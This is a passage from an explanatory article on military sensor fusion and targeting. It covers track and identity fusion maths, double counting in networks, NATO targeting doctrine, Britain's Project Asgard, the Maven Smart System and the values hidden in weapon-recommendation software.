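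A bad match affects everything that comes later because a track keeps its label. If a launcher and a bus pass each other at a crossroads and the software swaps their tracks, the bus gets the label "launcher" and all the evidence for it. Later calculations can then be about the wrong vehicle even if the software does them correctly.

### Updating the track

Once the software has matched the radar and drone reports, it averages them, giving more weight to the more precise sensor. The weight is one divided by the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. The radar's variance is 400 and the drone's is 100, so the drone's report gets four times the weight:

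fused position = (1,000/400 + 1,030/100) / (1/400 + 1/100) = 1,024 m

fused variance = 1 / (1/400 + 1/100) = 80

The square root of 80 is about 8.9, so the fused estimate is 1,024 m with a standard deviation of about 9 m, slightly better than the drone alone. The radar helps even though it is half as precise, because its error is unlikely to match the drone's.

The Kalman filter, the standard tracking method, reaches the same answer one report at a time. It starts from the radar's 1,000 m and moves part of the way towards the drone's 1,030 m. That part, called the gain, is the current variance divided by the sum of the two variances:

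gain = 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8

new position = 1,000 + 0.8 × (1,030 − 1,000) = 1,024 m

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 400 = 80

Between reports, the filter predicts where the vehicle has gone. Suppose the vehicle is moving away at 10 m/s, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s. Five seconds later, the filter puts it at 1,074 m. The uncertainty in speed adds a standard deviation of 10 m, or a variance of 100, so the total variance rises from 80 to 180 and the standard deviation to about 13 m. If the radar then reports 1,090 m with its usual standard deviation of 20 m, the gain is 180/(180 + 400), or 0.31. The filter moves the estimate to 1,079 m, and the standard deviation falls to about 11 m. A full filter would also correct the speed.

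Tracking is a repeated cycle in which uncertainty about the target grows between reports and shrinks with each new one. The calculation assumes that each sensor's stated error is accurate and that the sensors' errors are independent of each other.

### Updating the identity

A track's identity needs a different calculation because a vehicle cannot be 80% of the way from a bus to a launcher. The usual tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds:

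new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the sensor would give this report if the object were a launcher, divided by how often it would do so if the object were something else. In the earlier search for launchers, the starting odds were 1 to 199 and the classifier's ratio was 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, so one flag raised the odds to 47.5 to 199, a probability of about 19%.

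A flag from a second, equally accurate and independent sensor multiplies the odds by 47.5 again, to about 11.3 to 1, or the 92% given earlier. If the second sensor looks at the vehicle but does not flag it, the odds are instead multiplied by 0.05/0.98, and the probability falls to about 1%.

The rise from 19% to 92% is justified only if the two reports are independent. Suppose the second report only repeats the first, perhaps because another headquarters received the first sensor's report and sent it on. The repeat would be just as likely to arrive if the vehicle were a bus as if it were a launcher, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the correct probability stays at 19%. If the software treats the repeat as a new detection, it still shows 92%, and a second repeat would raise that to 99.8%.

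Partial dependence between sensors also makes a second detection much weaker evidence. Suppose the second sensor makes its own observation but wrongly flags half of the vehicles that the first sensor wrongly flagged, because many of them are good decoys. If it still flags 95% of the real launchers, its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The true probability that a vehicle flagged by both sensors is a launcher rises only to 31%, even though each sensor observed it separately.

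### How networks count the same evidence twice

When headquarters share tracks, the same data can easily be counted more than once. Suppose headquarters A tracks a vehicle by radar with a standard deviation of 20 m and sends the track to headquarters B. B passes it to C, and C sends it back to A. If A's software treats the returning track as new evidence, it averages the two and reports a standard deviation of 14 m. With four copies the reported figure falls to 10 m, and with sixteen to 5 m. The real uncertainty is still 20 m, because no sensor has measured the vehicle again.

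Engineers call this double counting, or "data incest", and it can happen without anyone copying a message. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists several hidden connections between the estimates of drones that share tracks of objects at sea. The drones may have started from the same assumptions, observed the same things, used the same model of how objects move, or relayed each other's information.

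Using context to identify objects can also lead to circular reasoning, in which software counts the same evidence twice. For example, it might label a truck as a command vehicle because the truck is beside a launcher, then become more confident that it identified the launcher correctly because the launcher is beside a command vehicle.

One defence against data incest is to control the shape of the network. Thomas explains that SAPIENT requires fusion nodes to form a tree, with exactly one path between any two of them, so that a report cannot return to its sender by another route. The Digital Targeting Web is planned to have many routes, which should make it harder to break but also make it easier for old information to return and be mistaken for new. Thomas listed the control of data incest in networks with loops as a subject for further research. A tree also would not help if two sensors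 mistook the same decoy for a real target.

Another defence is for B to send only its own latest observation instead of its whole fused track, so that A is less likely to receive its own information back. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends this where possible. It also recommends checking whether new measurements regularly differ from predictions by more than the software's stated uncertainty would allow, which would mean the software is overconfident.

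### Covariance intersection

Software often has to combine two tracks without knowing how much evidence they share. Covariance intersection is a cautious way to do so. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, it calculates:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ω x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/P₂]

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and software usually chooses the value that gives the smallest resulting uncertainty. The information in one track is multiplied by ω and the information in the other by 1 − ω, whereas ordinary fusion counts both in full. For positions in two or three dimensions, covariance matrices replace the variances, and matrix inverses replace 1/P. A covariance matrix records the error in each direction and how the errors are related.

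*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two estimates each have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion gives a combined variance of 0.5, which is too low if both estimates contain the same error. Covariance intersection with ω set to 0.5 gives a variance of 1, the same as either estimate alone.

With the radar and drone, setting ω to 0.5 gives the same estimate of 1,024 m, but with a standard deviation of 12.6 m instead of 8.9 m. The drone alone has a standard deviation of 10 m, so the software would choose ω to give it all the weight and report its estimate of 1,030 m. When sensors measure only one distance, covariance intersection can never give a smaller standard deviation than the better sensor.

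Covariance intersection is more useful when sensors are good at different things. Suppose a radar has a standard deviation of 10 m in distance and 50 m from side to side, and a camera has the reverse. Ordinary fusion calculates a standard deviation of 9.8 m in both directions. Covariance intersection calculates 13.9 m in both, which is more cautious but still far better than 50 m.

*Covariance Intersection-based Invariant Kalman Filtering(DInCIKF) for Distributed Pose Estimation* (2024) defines an estimate as consistent if its actual average squared error is no larger than the variance reported with it. Covariance intersection preserves this property when it fuses two tracks, however their errors are related, provided that each track was consistent to begin with. It does not protect against a misaligned radar or a camera that detects a decoy as a real target.

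This cautious method also wastes information. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the results as pessimistic because the method treats all the sources as totally correlated and cannot use any independent evidence they contain. Researchers have tried to recover some of that information. *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* (2024) describes a version that divides each track into a shared part and an independent part, but says that nobody can identify the independent part in practice. Another variant, ellipsoidal intersection, can produce inconsistent estimates.

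The same caution can apply to identity. If software averages the log odds from two sensors instead of multiplying their likelihood ratios, two reports of 19% combine to give 19%. This is correct if one report repeats the other, but if the sensors are independent, the officer sees 19% instead of the correct 92% and may ignore a launcher.

Measuring the dependence between two sensors' errors would be better than assuming the worst. Graf explains that this requires recording both sensors' errors on the same objects at the same times, because separate tests of each sensor cannot reveal the dependence. In one of his examples, the main errors of two sensors point in perpendicular directions, so they appear unrelated, yet one part of their errors has a correlation of 90%. An army could therefore know exactly how accurate its radar and its drone each are without knowing how much confidence their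 agreement justifies.

### Early, intermediate and late fusion in learned systems

The methods described so far process each sensor's data separately and then combine the results, which engineers call late fusion. Neural networks can also combine information earlier, before any sensor has produced a label.

In early fusion, a neural network receives raw or lightly processed data from several sensors together, such as a camera's pixels and a radar's distance readings. The combined data may reveal a faint target that neither sensor would have detected alone. Early fusion requires sending large amounts of data over the communications network and aligning the sensors precisely, since a small pointing error matches the radar reading to the wrong pixels.

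In intermediate fusion, each sensor has its own neural network, which turns the data into features, the numbers the network uses internally to represent patterns. Another network then combines the features, often on a shared map seen from above. Features keep more detail than finished labels and usually need less bandwidth than raw data. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, modern systems often work this way. SAPIENT is closer to late fusion because its sensors send detections, tracks and labels.

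Late fusion handles sensor failure most simply. If a camera fails and reports the failure, the fusion software continues with the radar. An early or intermediate fusion system may instead receive a black image, and the effect on its output is hard to predict if developers trained it only with a working camera. They can reduce the problem by switching off sensors at random during training, so that the network learns to work without them.

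A sensor that still works, but poorly, is harder to handle. Late fusion relies on the sensor's own confidence score, which may stay high in fog even when the label is wrong. A network that receives both sensors' data could learn to rely more on the radar when images are blurred. However, its training data would need to include enough fog, and fog in war may be of a different kind.

Late fusion and networks that compare the underlying signals also respond differently to deception. Suppose an inflatable launcher fools a camera and its metal reflectors fool a radar. Late fusion combines the two confident labels and calculates a 92% probability that the object is a launcher. A network that compares the underlying signals might detect that the radar return does not match the shape in the image, if its training included similar decoys. But if it had learned to rely mainly on the camera, the inflatable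 alone might fool it.

The evidence does not yet justify trusting learned fusion under attack. The mapping chapter of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* treats robustness, interpretability and performance in new settings as open research questions for systems that learn every step from raw data to result. A fair comparison would test all three designs on the same scenes while switching off, delaying or feeding false signals to one sensor at a time.

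Earlier fusion also makes errors harder to trace. With late fusion, an officer can compare the radar's report with the drone's and see that they differ. A person can't interpret the features in an intermediate system. Steinberg and colleagues add that machine learning may go directly from measurements to a judgement about the situation, in which case there may be no individual tracks to check.

### What one symbol leaves out

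Suppose an officer's screen shows a red diamond at 1,024 m with the label "missile launcher, 92%". The label looks the same whether the diamond rests on two independent observations or on one observation that reached the headquarters twice.

The fused position's standard deviation of 9 m is calculated only from the radar's and drone's reported errors, so the 30 m between their position reports does not affect it. The identity score also hides disagreement between sensors. If a third independent sensor of the same accuracy observed the vehicle but did not flag it, the probability would fall from 92% to 37%. An officer who sees only 37% cannot tell whether all the sensors gave weak evidence or two gave strong evidence that conflicted with the third's. If the sensors conflict, a closer look at the vehicle might explain why.

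Operators can easily miss how old the last report is because the software keeps moving the symbol along its predicted path. In the earlier example, with the speed uncertain by 2 m/s, the standard deviation of the position grows from 9 m to about 61 m after 30 seconds without a report. This calculation holds only if the vehicle has not stopped or turned. A symbol that moves smoothly along a road may look more reliable than one that jumps with each new measurement, even though the jumping symbol is based on more recent evidence.

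A system can keep a record of the observations behind a fused picture and let the officer open it. The record would have to list each original observation, when the sensor made it, what route it took, and which observations disagreed. A unique number for each observation would let the software recognise repeats. The Ministry of Defence asks industry for traceable sources throughout its 2026 catalogue. It also lists an open question about provenance, the record of where information came from: how to preserve it when systems combine sources.

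Secrecy complicates this. The same catalogue includes the question of how to preserve handling caveats, the rules on who may see a piece of information, after that information has been fused into something new. Two allies might each report a launcher without naming the source, because naming it would reveal a satellite or an agent. The officer who most needs to know whether both reports came from the same satellite may not have clearance to find out.

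## How a fused picture becomes a decision to strike

An officer whose screen shows "missile launcher, 92%" knows roughly where an object is and what it probably is. People have to make seven judgements about it before anyone fires. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, the 2021 manual for the six-phase cycle that British forces use, divides most of this work among analysts, lawyers, planners and a commander. The table compares those roles with what recent British and American software can do.

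| Judgement | What goes in | What software does | What people do | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominate the target | Tracks, other intelligence, the commander's objectives | Flags objects and gathers data on them | Analysts propose the target and explain why it matters | Nations and subordinate commands can nominate |
| Confirm its identity | Images, radar returns, intercepted signals | Labels objects and scores the labels | Analysts accept or reject the label, or ask for another look | The commander, who must do everything feasible to verify it |
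| Check its legal status | The target's use, protected sites, rules of engagement | Can compare its position with lists of protected sites | Legal advisers give advice | The commander or a delegate, at a validation board |
| Rank it | Objectives, threat, time available | Sorts targets | Staff argue for their priorities | The commander, who approves the final list |
| Match it to an effector | Range, ammunition, fuel, flight time | Suggests and ranks weapons | Planners check the suggestion or choose another weapon | The commander, who assigns forces |
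| Estimate civilian harm | Weapon effects, nearby buildings and people | Models the weapon's effects | Trained analysts look for ways to reduce the harm | The commander, who judges whether the harm would be excessive |
| Authorise the strike | All of the above | Passes on the request and the order | Someone approves, refuses or waits | Whoever holds "target engagement authority" |

In short-notice targeting, staff may make all seven decisions in minutes, and one officer may make several of them. NATO also recognises "combat engagement" for fights too immediate for either kind of targeting, such as a tank crew shooting at a tank in front of it.

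### From a symbol to a valid target

Under NATO's standards, a basic file on a possible target describes it and gives its identity, location, function and significance. Software can take the location and a likely identity from the track. Significance is harder to establish, because a launcher, for example, is significant only if its loss would serve the commander's objectives. An analyst has to argue that it would, and the launcher stays on a list of candidates until a validation board accepts it.

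Under NATO's definition, confirming the identity means reaching "reasonable certainty" that the object is a valid military objective. The definition gives no percentage, so when software shows a score of 92%, someone has to decide whether that is certain enough and whether to believe the score. In the earlier example with good decoys, the software showed 92% when the true figure was 31%.

The obvious remedy is to look again with a different kind of sensor, but *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a RUSI paper by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), warns that such sensors may be in short supply in a large war. A Russian field army's radio and radar signals alone could point to hundreds of possible targets, and some of those signals would be fake.

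Staff can also identify an object correctly and still have no right to attack it. A mobile-phone mast may serve a town and relay signals for enemy drones. If staff doubt whether a normally civilian object is helping the enemy's military action, NATO tells them to presume that it is not. If they establish that it is, they still have to weigh the harm to people who depend on it. Legal advisers should take part from the beginning, but the commander is responsible for the decision. NATO requires a formal record of the advice and the decision.

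Two lists support this check. A no-strike list contains places and things that forces must not attack, such as hospitals. A restricted target list contains valid military targets with conditions attached, such as a bridge that forces may attack only after their own troops have crossed it. A place can be on the no-strike list for reasons of policy as well as law. Germany insisted on this point in a formal reservation to the earlier, 2016 edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9*, because it did not want every attack on a listed object to count as a violation of law.

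Software can compare a target's position with a no-strike list almost instantly, but the list contains only what people have entered. A clinic that opened last week may be missing, but an object's absence from the list does not make an attack on it lawful. A listed building may lose its protection if the enemy starts using it for military purposes. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction on the subject, *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), therefore covers how to create entries, verify them and change their status.

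### Estimating harm to civilians

NATO has no method of its own for estimating civilian harm and uses the American one, collateral damage estimation. Certified analysts consider where the target is and which civilian buildings are nearby, then work out whether a different weapon, method or time of attack would reduce the risk. American analysts qualify in a five-day course, according to a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026).

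The estimate depends on the weapon, so staff cannot simply work down the table row by row. A smaller warhead may put fewer people at risk but be less likely to destroy the launcher. If it fails, a second strike could put the same people at risk again. Planners may therefore go back and forth between the weapon and the estimate several times.

The result approximates the damage. It is not enough to determine whether the harm would be excessive, because that also depends on the military advantage. NATO describes the method as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it.

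American forces have also used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needs higher approval. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that having such a number forces commanders to discuss what harm they would accept. But commanders may wrongly treat any strike below the number as already approved. NATO tries to prevent this by requiring the commander to judge each target separately, even when the expected harm is within an approved level.

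Estimates of civilian deaths also need to be checked against the results of real strikes. Defense Daily reported an argument that this would help whether the method runs high or low, since correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom and correcting underestimates would protect civilians. The check requires investigators to find out how many people died. A study of British practice hosted by Ceasefire (2026) described the precautions as robust and highly effective in recent operations. Tollast and colleagues treat it as the Ministry of Defence's own account, so the praise is probably self-assessment. The study also found that the absence of mass-casualty incidents had reduced the pressure to improve investigations, and it identified a risk in a more intense war. Good results in small campaigns may have left Britain less able to notice when its estimates are wrong.

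### Who may give the order

In Britain, a Targeting and Effects Directive defines what the military may target and who may make which decisions. Rules of engagement set the circumstances in which it may use force. These rules can be stricter than the law, for example by banning attacks near a border, but not looser.

The British Ministry of Defence releases its targeting policy and its rules of engagement manual to the public only with passages removed. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on freedom-of-information disputes, upheld the redactions to the targeting policy in its *Ministry of Defence* (2023) and to the manual in its *Decision notice* (2025).

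Target engagement authority is the power to approve an attack. A commander who holds it may pass it down if the operation's plan allows. How far down depends on the kind of target, the weapon, the risk and the expected civilian harm. In a hypothetical operation, a brigade commander might approve attacks on armoured vehicles in open country, while a division commander decides on any attack that might kill civilians. Some targets, such as a large dam, might need a minister's approval. NATO uses the term "sensitive targets" for those that need review at its strategic level or by a national government.

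This arrangement suits small campaigns. Tollast and colleagues write that counter-terrorism forces might carry out one planned operation every few weeks and a few short-notice strikes a day, so senior officials grew used to following sensitive cases closely. A large war could bring hundreds of strikes a day. Spending ten minutes on each of 300 targets would take a commander 50 hours.

Tollast and colleagues conclude that middle-ranking and even junior officers would have to approve most strikes. They think existing procedures allow this and that the obstacle is habit. Ministers may also be growing less willing to let others take risks. One official told the researchers that pictures of damage now appear on social media at once and bring immediate demands for ministers to answer for it.

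Delegation also has military disadvantages. A brigade might use its drones to hunt enemy drone crews when destroying a rail bridge would have cut off those crews' supplies. It might also destroy a phone mast that friendly forces need. A junior officer decides sooner and often has a better view of the local ground, but does not see what the rest of the force is trying to do.

### How Project Asgard passes a target along

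The British Army began Project Asgard in October 2024 to shorten the work that headquarters do between sighting and strike. In Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD; the British Army’s path to doubling lethality* (2025), Sam Cranny-Evans describes the old method as "swivel chairing": officers turn their chairs towards each other to explain what their separate screens show. Asgard connects the screens. In his account, a target passes through six steps:

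1. A reconnaissance drone films the ground, and Altra, software from the company Helsing, picks out possible targets in the video.
2. Altra produces a "cursor on target" message, a standard format for reporting what is where. An app that soldiers use as a shared map helps to pass it on.
3. Lattice, from Anduril, carries the message across the network to the other systems.
4. The target appears in SitaWare, command software from Systematic, where the commander follows the battle and decides what to attack.
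5. PRIISM, from Research Innovations, covers legal review, the estimate of civilian harm and the choice of weapon.
6. The order goes to CGI's fire-control system for artillery, or to Helsing's software for its HX-2 strike drone.

PRIISM covers three judgements that several people used to make. It is a digital version of an existing headquarters team that coordinates ground fire with aircraft, so it may mainly move files between the people who do the checks. Calibre Defence does not explain how much of the legal review a lawyer did.

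The order of the steps also matters. The army gave Janes a slightly different order, "sense-identify-weapon-decide-effect" (Rozouvan, 2025, *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed*). In that version, the software suggests a weapon before the officer decides. The officer then faces a proposal to attack a specific target with a specific weapon, and has less reason to ask first whether to attack at all.

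Officials hope that checks will stop causing delay. According to a planning slide for the Digital Targeting Web, assurance, law, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues, who quote the slide, object that every check adds a step and so takes time. That is true compared with having no check, but replacing a slow check with a quick digital one can still speed up the process, provided that the new check catches the same mistakes.

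### The Estonian trial and the claims about speed

The ministry awarded contracts in January 2025, and the 4th Light Brigade tried a prototype in Estonia that May, during Exercise Hedgehog. That was very fast for an army project. Breaking Defense's *UK’s Project ASGARD plots next steps following live trials in Estonia* (2025) reports that Samsung smartphones connected 850 soldiers to the network. French and Estonian troops used it too. The equipment was limited, though it included small Parrot quadcopters for finding targets and the Dart 250, a one-way attack drone.

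The main claim about the results comes from a UK Ministry of Defence press release, *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, in which General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, said, "What took hours, now takes minutes." An unnamed senior officer went further at the July presentation that Rozouvan attended, claiming that "hours or even days" had become "seconds or minutes".

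The two claims differ widely, and the ministry published no measurements with either. It did not give the number of targets, the times before and after, or when timing started and stopped. The officer was describing the "digital targeting chain", which may leave out the time people spend thinking. Asgard very probably saves time, because sending a message is quicker than explaining it across a room. Nobody outside the project can tell how much time it saves, or how many mistakes it causes or prevents. A useful test would have equally trained staff process the same targets, including some decoys and protected sites, with the old and new methods, and would count wrong approvals as well as the time taken.

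The claims about lethality are weaker. Walker said that Asgard "helps double our lethality", and the army aims to triple it by 2030 and eventually multiply it by ten. The press release does not define lethality or explain how to measure it. Calibre Defence points out that finding targets faster does not give the brigade more to fire at them. A brigade that can approve 60 strikes a day but gets only 20 munitions will carry out only 20. The network also stops working if the enemy jams its radio links, and Calibre Defence found no clear plan for that.

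Defence sources told Breaking Defense that a future Asgard would detect targets, choose weapons and direct aircraft or drones to the targets by itself, after "final confirmation" by commanders "on-the-loop". Final confirmation and being on the loop are different arrangements, because a commander who has to confirm each strike is in the loop.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System is the much larger American equivalent. Palantir, a software company, builds it. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and American forces used it heavily against Iran in 2026. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

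Maven puts many sources of information on one map. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 in 2024. Image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite or drone pictures and draw a yellow box around each. An analyst can confirm or correct the label. The user then selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result on the same screen.

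Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff had previously worked in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled spending about 97% of the time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If those figures are roughly right, software could save a great deal of time without affecting any of the judgements.

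The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting unit from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSET's *MWI Podcast* (2024), a web page from a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the narrower claim that the corps can target artillery as efficiently as the best earlier unit. Efficiency measures output, and 20 people who produce as many targets as 2,000 once did have far less time for each, unless most of the 2,000 were moving data. Cukor's figures suggest that many were, but an exercise against a pretend enemy cannot show how often 20 people would approve a strike on the wrong building.

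### What language models added

Image recognition labels objects, and large language models let an analyst question Maven in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US mapping intelligence agency, said the models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time, help interpret what an enemy intends, and suggest courses of action.

CSIS lists several tools that use these models. Maven Threads answers questions about documents users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access a unit's own information. Maven Logic lets staff build functions without writing code. Another feature uses a library of disclosure rules to help determine which intelligence the United States may share with an ally. That task is notoriously slow and could delay a joint operation, though it has nothing to do with choosing targets.

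Anthropic's Claude supplied these features and was the first model from a leading AI company on the classified networks where Maven runs. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon remove limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, so these tools may now use a different model.

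An unnamed official says in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats the figure without data to support it. Language models also change what an officer has to check. The officer can test the label "launcher" by looking at the picture, but has no such quick way to test a statement that the enemy is preparing to attack.

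### The values inside a weapon recommendation

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), Blanchard and Bruun of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, distinguish three things that decision-support systems do: describe, predict and recommend. A system describes when it labels an object as a launcher, predicts when it forecasts that the launcher will fire, and recommends when it proposes using rockets against it. To recommend, the system needs some measure of what counts as a good result.

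The weapon-target assignment problem shows how that measure works. It asks how to share out a limited number of weapons so that the enemy keeps as little as possible of what matters. The standard version minimises

expected surviving value = Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i would destroy it. The term xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 otherwise, and each weapon can go to only one target. Π multiplies the chances that the target survives each weapon aimed at it, and Σ sums over all the targets.

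Suppose a commander has one missile and two possible targets. One is a radar with a value of 10, which the missile has a 0.5 chance of destroying. The other is a truck with a value of 4, which the missile has a 0.9 chance of destroying.

| Radar's value | Surviving value if the missile goes to the radar | Surviving value if it goes to the truck | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 × 0.5 + 4 = 9 | 10 + 4 × 0.1 = 10.4 | Radar |
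| 7 | 7 × 0.5 + 4 = 7.5 | 7 + 4 × 0.1 = 7.4 | Truck |

The missile, the targets and the chances of success are the same in both rows. The recommendation changes because someone rated the radar at 7 instead of 10, which is below the tipping point of 7.2. Engineers can estimate the chance of success by firing missiles at test targets, but they cannot test whether a radar is worth 10. Whoever entered that rating, perhaps weeks before, was interpreting what the commander wanted.

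Uncertainty about identity can also reverse the result. If there is a 60% chance that the radar is real, attacking it gains 10 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 3 points, compared with 3.6 for the truck. This scoring is sensible if the target might instead be an inflatable decoy. If it might be a civilian weather station, the formula still gives a mistaken strike a score of zero, as if the only loss were the missile.

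Designers can account for civilian harm in two main ways, both of which require them to choose a number that the law does not specify. They can subtract points for each expected death. With the radar at its original value of 10, attacking it gains 5 points and attacking the truck gains 3.6. If only the attack on the radar endangers civilians, with two expected deaths, the software recommends the truck once the deduction exceeds 0.7 points per death. Someone therefore has to value a life on the same scale as trucks and radars. Alternatively, designers can have the software reject every option above a fixed number of expected deaths. The software then scores an option just below the limit as if it endangered nobody.

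The basic formula also never recommends holding fire, because any shot with some chance of destroying something of value lowers the total. A commander may want to save the missile for tomorrow, or follow the truck to find the depot it came from, but the software will account for those choices only if its designers include them.

The values are harder to notice in larger problems. Ten weapons and ten targets allow ten billion assignments if every weapon fires. No officer can compare them all, and software often uses a good assignment that it can find quickly rather than searching for the best one. Calibre Defence and CSIS do not describe the formulas that Asgard and Maven use. Whatever the formulas are, an officer who sees only "attack the radar" cannot tell that a slightly lower value for the radar would have sent the missile to the truck.

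### Ranking, defaults and missing options

How software presents its suggestions can matter as much as how it calculates them. Suppose it offers three ways to destroy a launcher at the edge of a village.

| Option | Time to strike | Chance of success | Civilians at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket artillery | 4 minutes | 0.8 | 6 |
| Strike drone | 12 minutes | 0.7 | 1 |
| Jet with a guided bomb | 25 minutes | 0.9 | 3 |

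With the same figures on the screen, the rockets come first if the software sorts by speed, the jet if it sorts by chance of success, and the drone if it sorts by risk to civilians. An officer with half an hour can read the whole table, but one with 30 seconds may look only at the top line. CSIS gives time, distance and fuel as examples of factors from Maven's public demonstrations. Maven also shows where civilians are, so an officer can take them into account, but their locations may not affect which option comes first.

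Ranking also determines which targets staff examine, even when a person approves every strike. If sensors produce 400 possible targets and staff have time for the top 20, the other 380 go unexamined, although nobody decided to skip them. Some of those may be more important than anything in the top 20.

Defaults influence choices by making the alternatives take more effort. If the software has already selected the rockets, accepting them may take one click, while changing to the drone takes several and perhaps a written reason. The officer can still change the selection, but under pressure has a reason not to. Tollast and colleagues quote another slide that gives a larger default, "automation by default, human by exception", as a principle for British targeting. Under that principle, whoever writes the rule for exceptions decides which cases a person considers at all.

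Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an openly fictional story from a group that monitors civilian harm, combines several of these effects. A system scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to an enemy army, and classes anyone who scores 7 or more as a member. One man scores exactly 7. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. The story isn't evidence of how any army behaves, but it illustrates how much the choice of threshold matters, because the system would not have classed the man as an enemy if the threshold had been 8.

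Omissions are the hardest flaws to notice in a list of options. The list for the village launcher contains three ways to destroy it. An officer might prefer to jam its communications or wait until it drives away from the houses, but the list includes neither. A system that can suggest only weapons narrows the decision from what to do about the launcher to which weapon to use against it.

Blanchard and Bruun warn that a person in this position can become a "passive approver". Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, is one cause, but an officer with perfect judgement would have a similar problem, because someone shown three options may not learn that there was a fourth. Designers could reduce the problem by letting officers sort the list in more than one way, showing which options the software rejected, and always including the choice to wait.

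## How the effect is delivered and its result assessed

After an officer approves an attack on a launcher, the weapon still has to reach it, and the weapon's software may make further choices on the way. Someone then has to find out what the weapon hit.

Effects include strikes, jamming, cyber operations and deception. Deception misleads the enemy, for instance by broadcasting radio traffic that makes a brigade appear to be somewhere it is not. Effects that destroy nothing can still harm civilians. A jammer that blocks satellite navigation also blocks it for ambulances, and malicious code can spread to a hospital's computers.

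### What a weapon still decides after release

Weapons differ in how much people fix beforehand and in whether anyone can call them off.

| Weapon | What people fix before release | What the weapon does alone | Can a person abort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided shell | Coordinates | Steers to them | Normally no |
| Fire-and-forget missile, locked on before launch | One target | Follows it | Normally no |
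| Missile that searches an area | Area and type of target | Picks a target and hits it | Only if it has a data link |
| Loitering munition with a working link | Area to watch | Flies and tracks; the operator approves the target | Yes, until shortly before impact |
| Drone that has lost its link | One target, or only a type of target | Finishes the attack | No |

A guided shell uses satellite navigation to reach a point on the map and does not detect what is there. If the shell flies for 80 seconds, a bus that is 800 m from the point at firing and travelling towards it at 10 m/s will arrive at the same time as the shell.

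A Javelin follows the tank that a soldier locked it onto before firing. Users of Britain's Dual Mode Brimstone missile can program it to search a set area, then identify, track and strike vehicles there, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022). In that mode a person chooses the area but not the vehicle. The missile could arguably be labelled either autonomous or semi-autonomous, because the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category includes weapons meant to engage only "specific target groups", as Watts told a parliamentary inquiry in 2023 in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*.

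A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles while its operator looks for a target. Britain has ordered the American Switchblade 300, which weighs about 2.5 kg and has a range of about 10 km. Its manufacturer says that operators must approve each strike and can "wave off" the attack if, for example, a civilian appears.

That option depends on the radio link, which enemy jamming may cut in the last few hundred metres. Some designers therefore let the operator mark a target in the video, after which the drone follows it without help. If the link then fails, the drone carries on and nobody can stop it. Designers could make it turn away instead, but then an enemy could defeat every attack with a jammer.

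A drone that chooses its own target after losing contact is more autonomous still. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that Kargu-2 munitions in Libya had been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". The Turkish manufacturer disputes this. Watts explains that such disputes are hard to settle because outsiders can study a weapon's advertised functions but generally cannot verify what its operator did.

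Blanchard and Bruun point out that an autonomous weapon can turn a false identification directly into an attack, whereas with decision support a person has to act on it first. Being able to abort the attack gives people another chance to catch the mistake, but only if new information reaches them before impact.

### Automatic air defence

Air defence is the longest-running case of machines engaging targets by themselves. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers its last 2 km in under seven seconds, too little time for a sailor to notice it, report it and get permission to fire. Navies therefore made automatic guns their last layer of defence. The Phalanx, which British warships carry, can reportedly track six targets at once. Once its crew switches on automatic mode, it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology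 cites an estimate that 89 countries use some form of automatic air defence.

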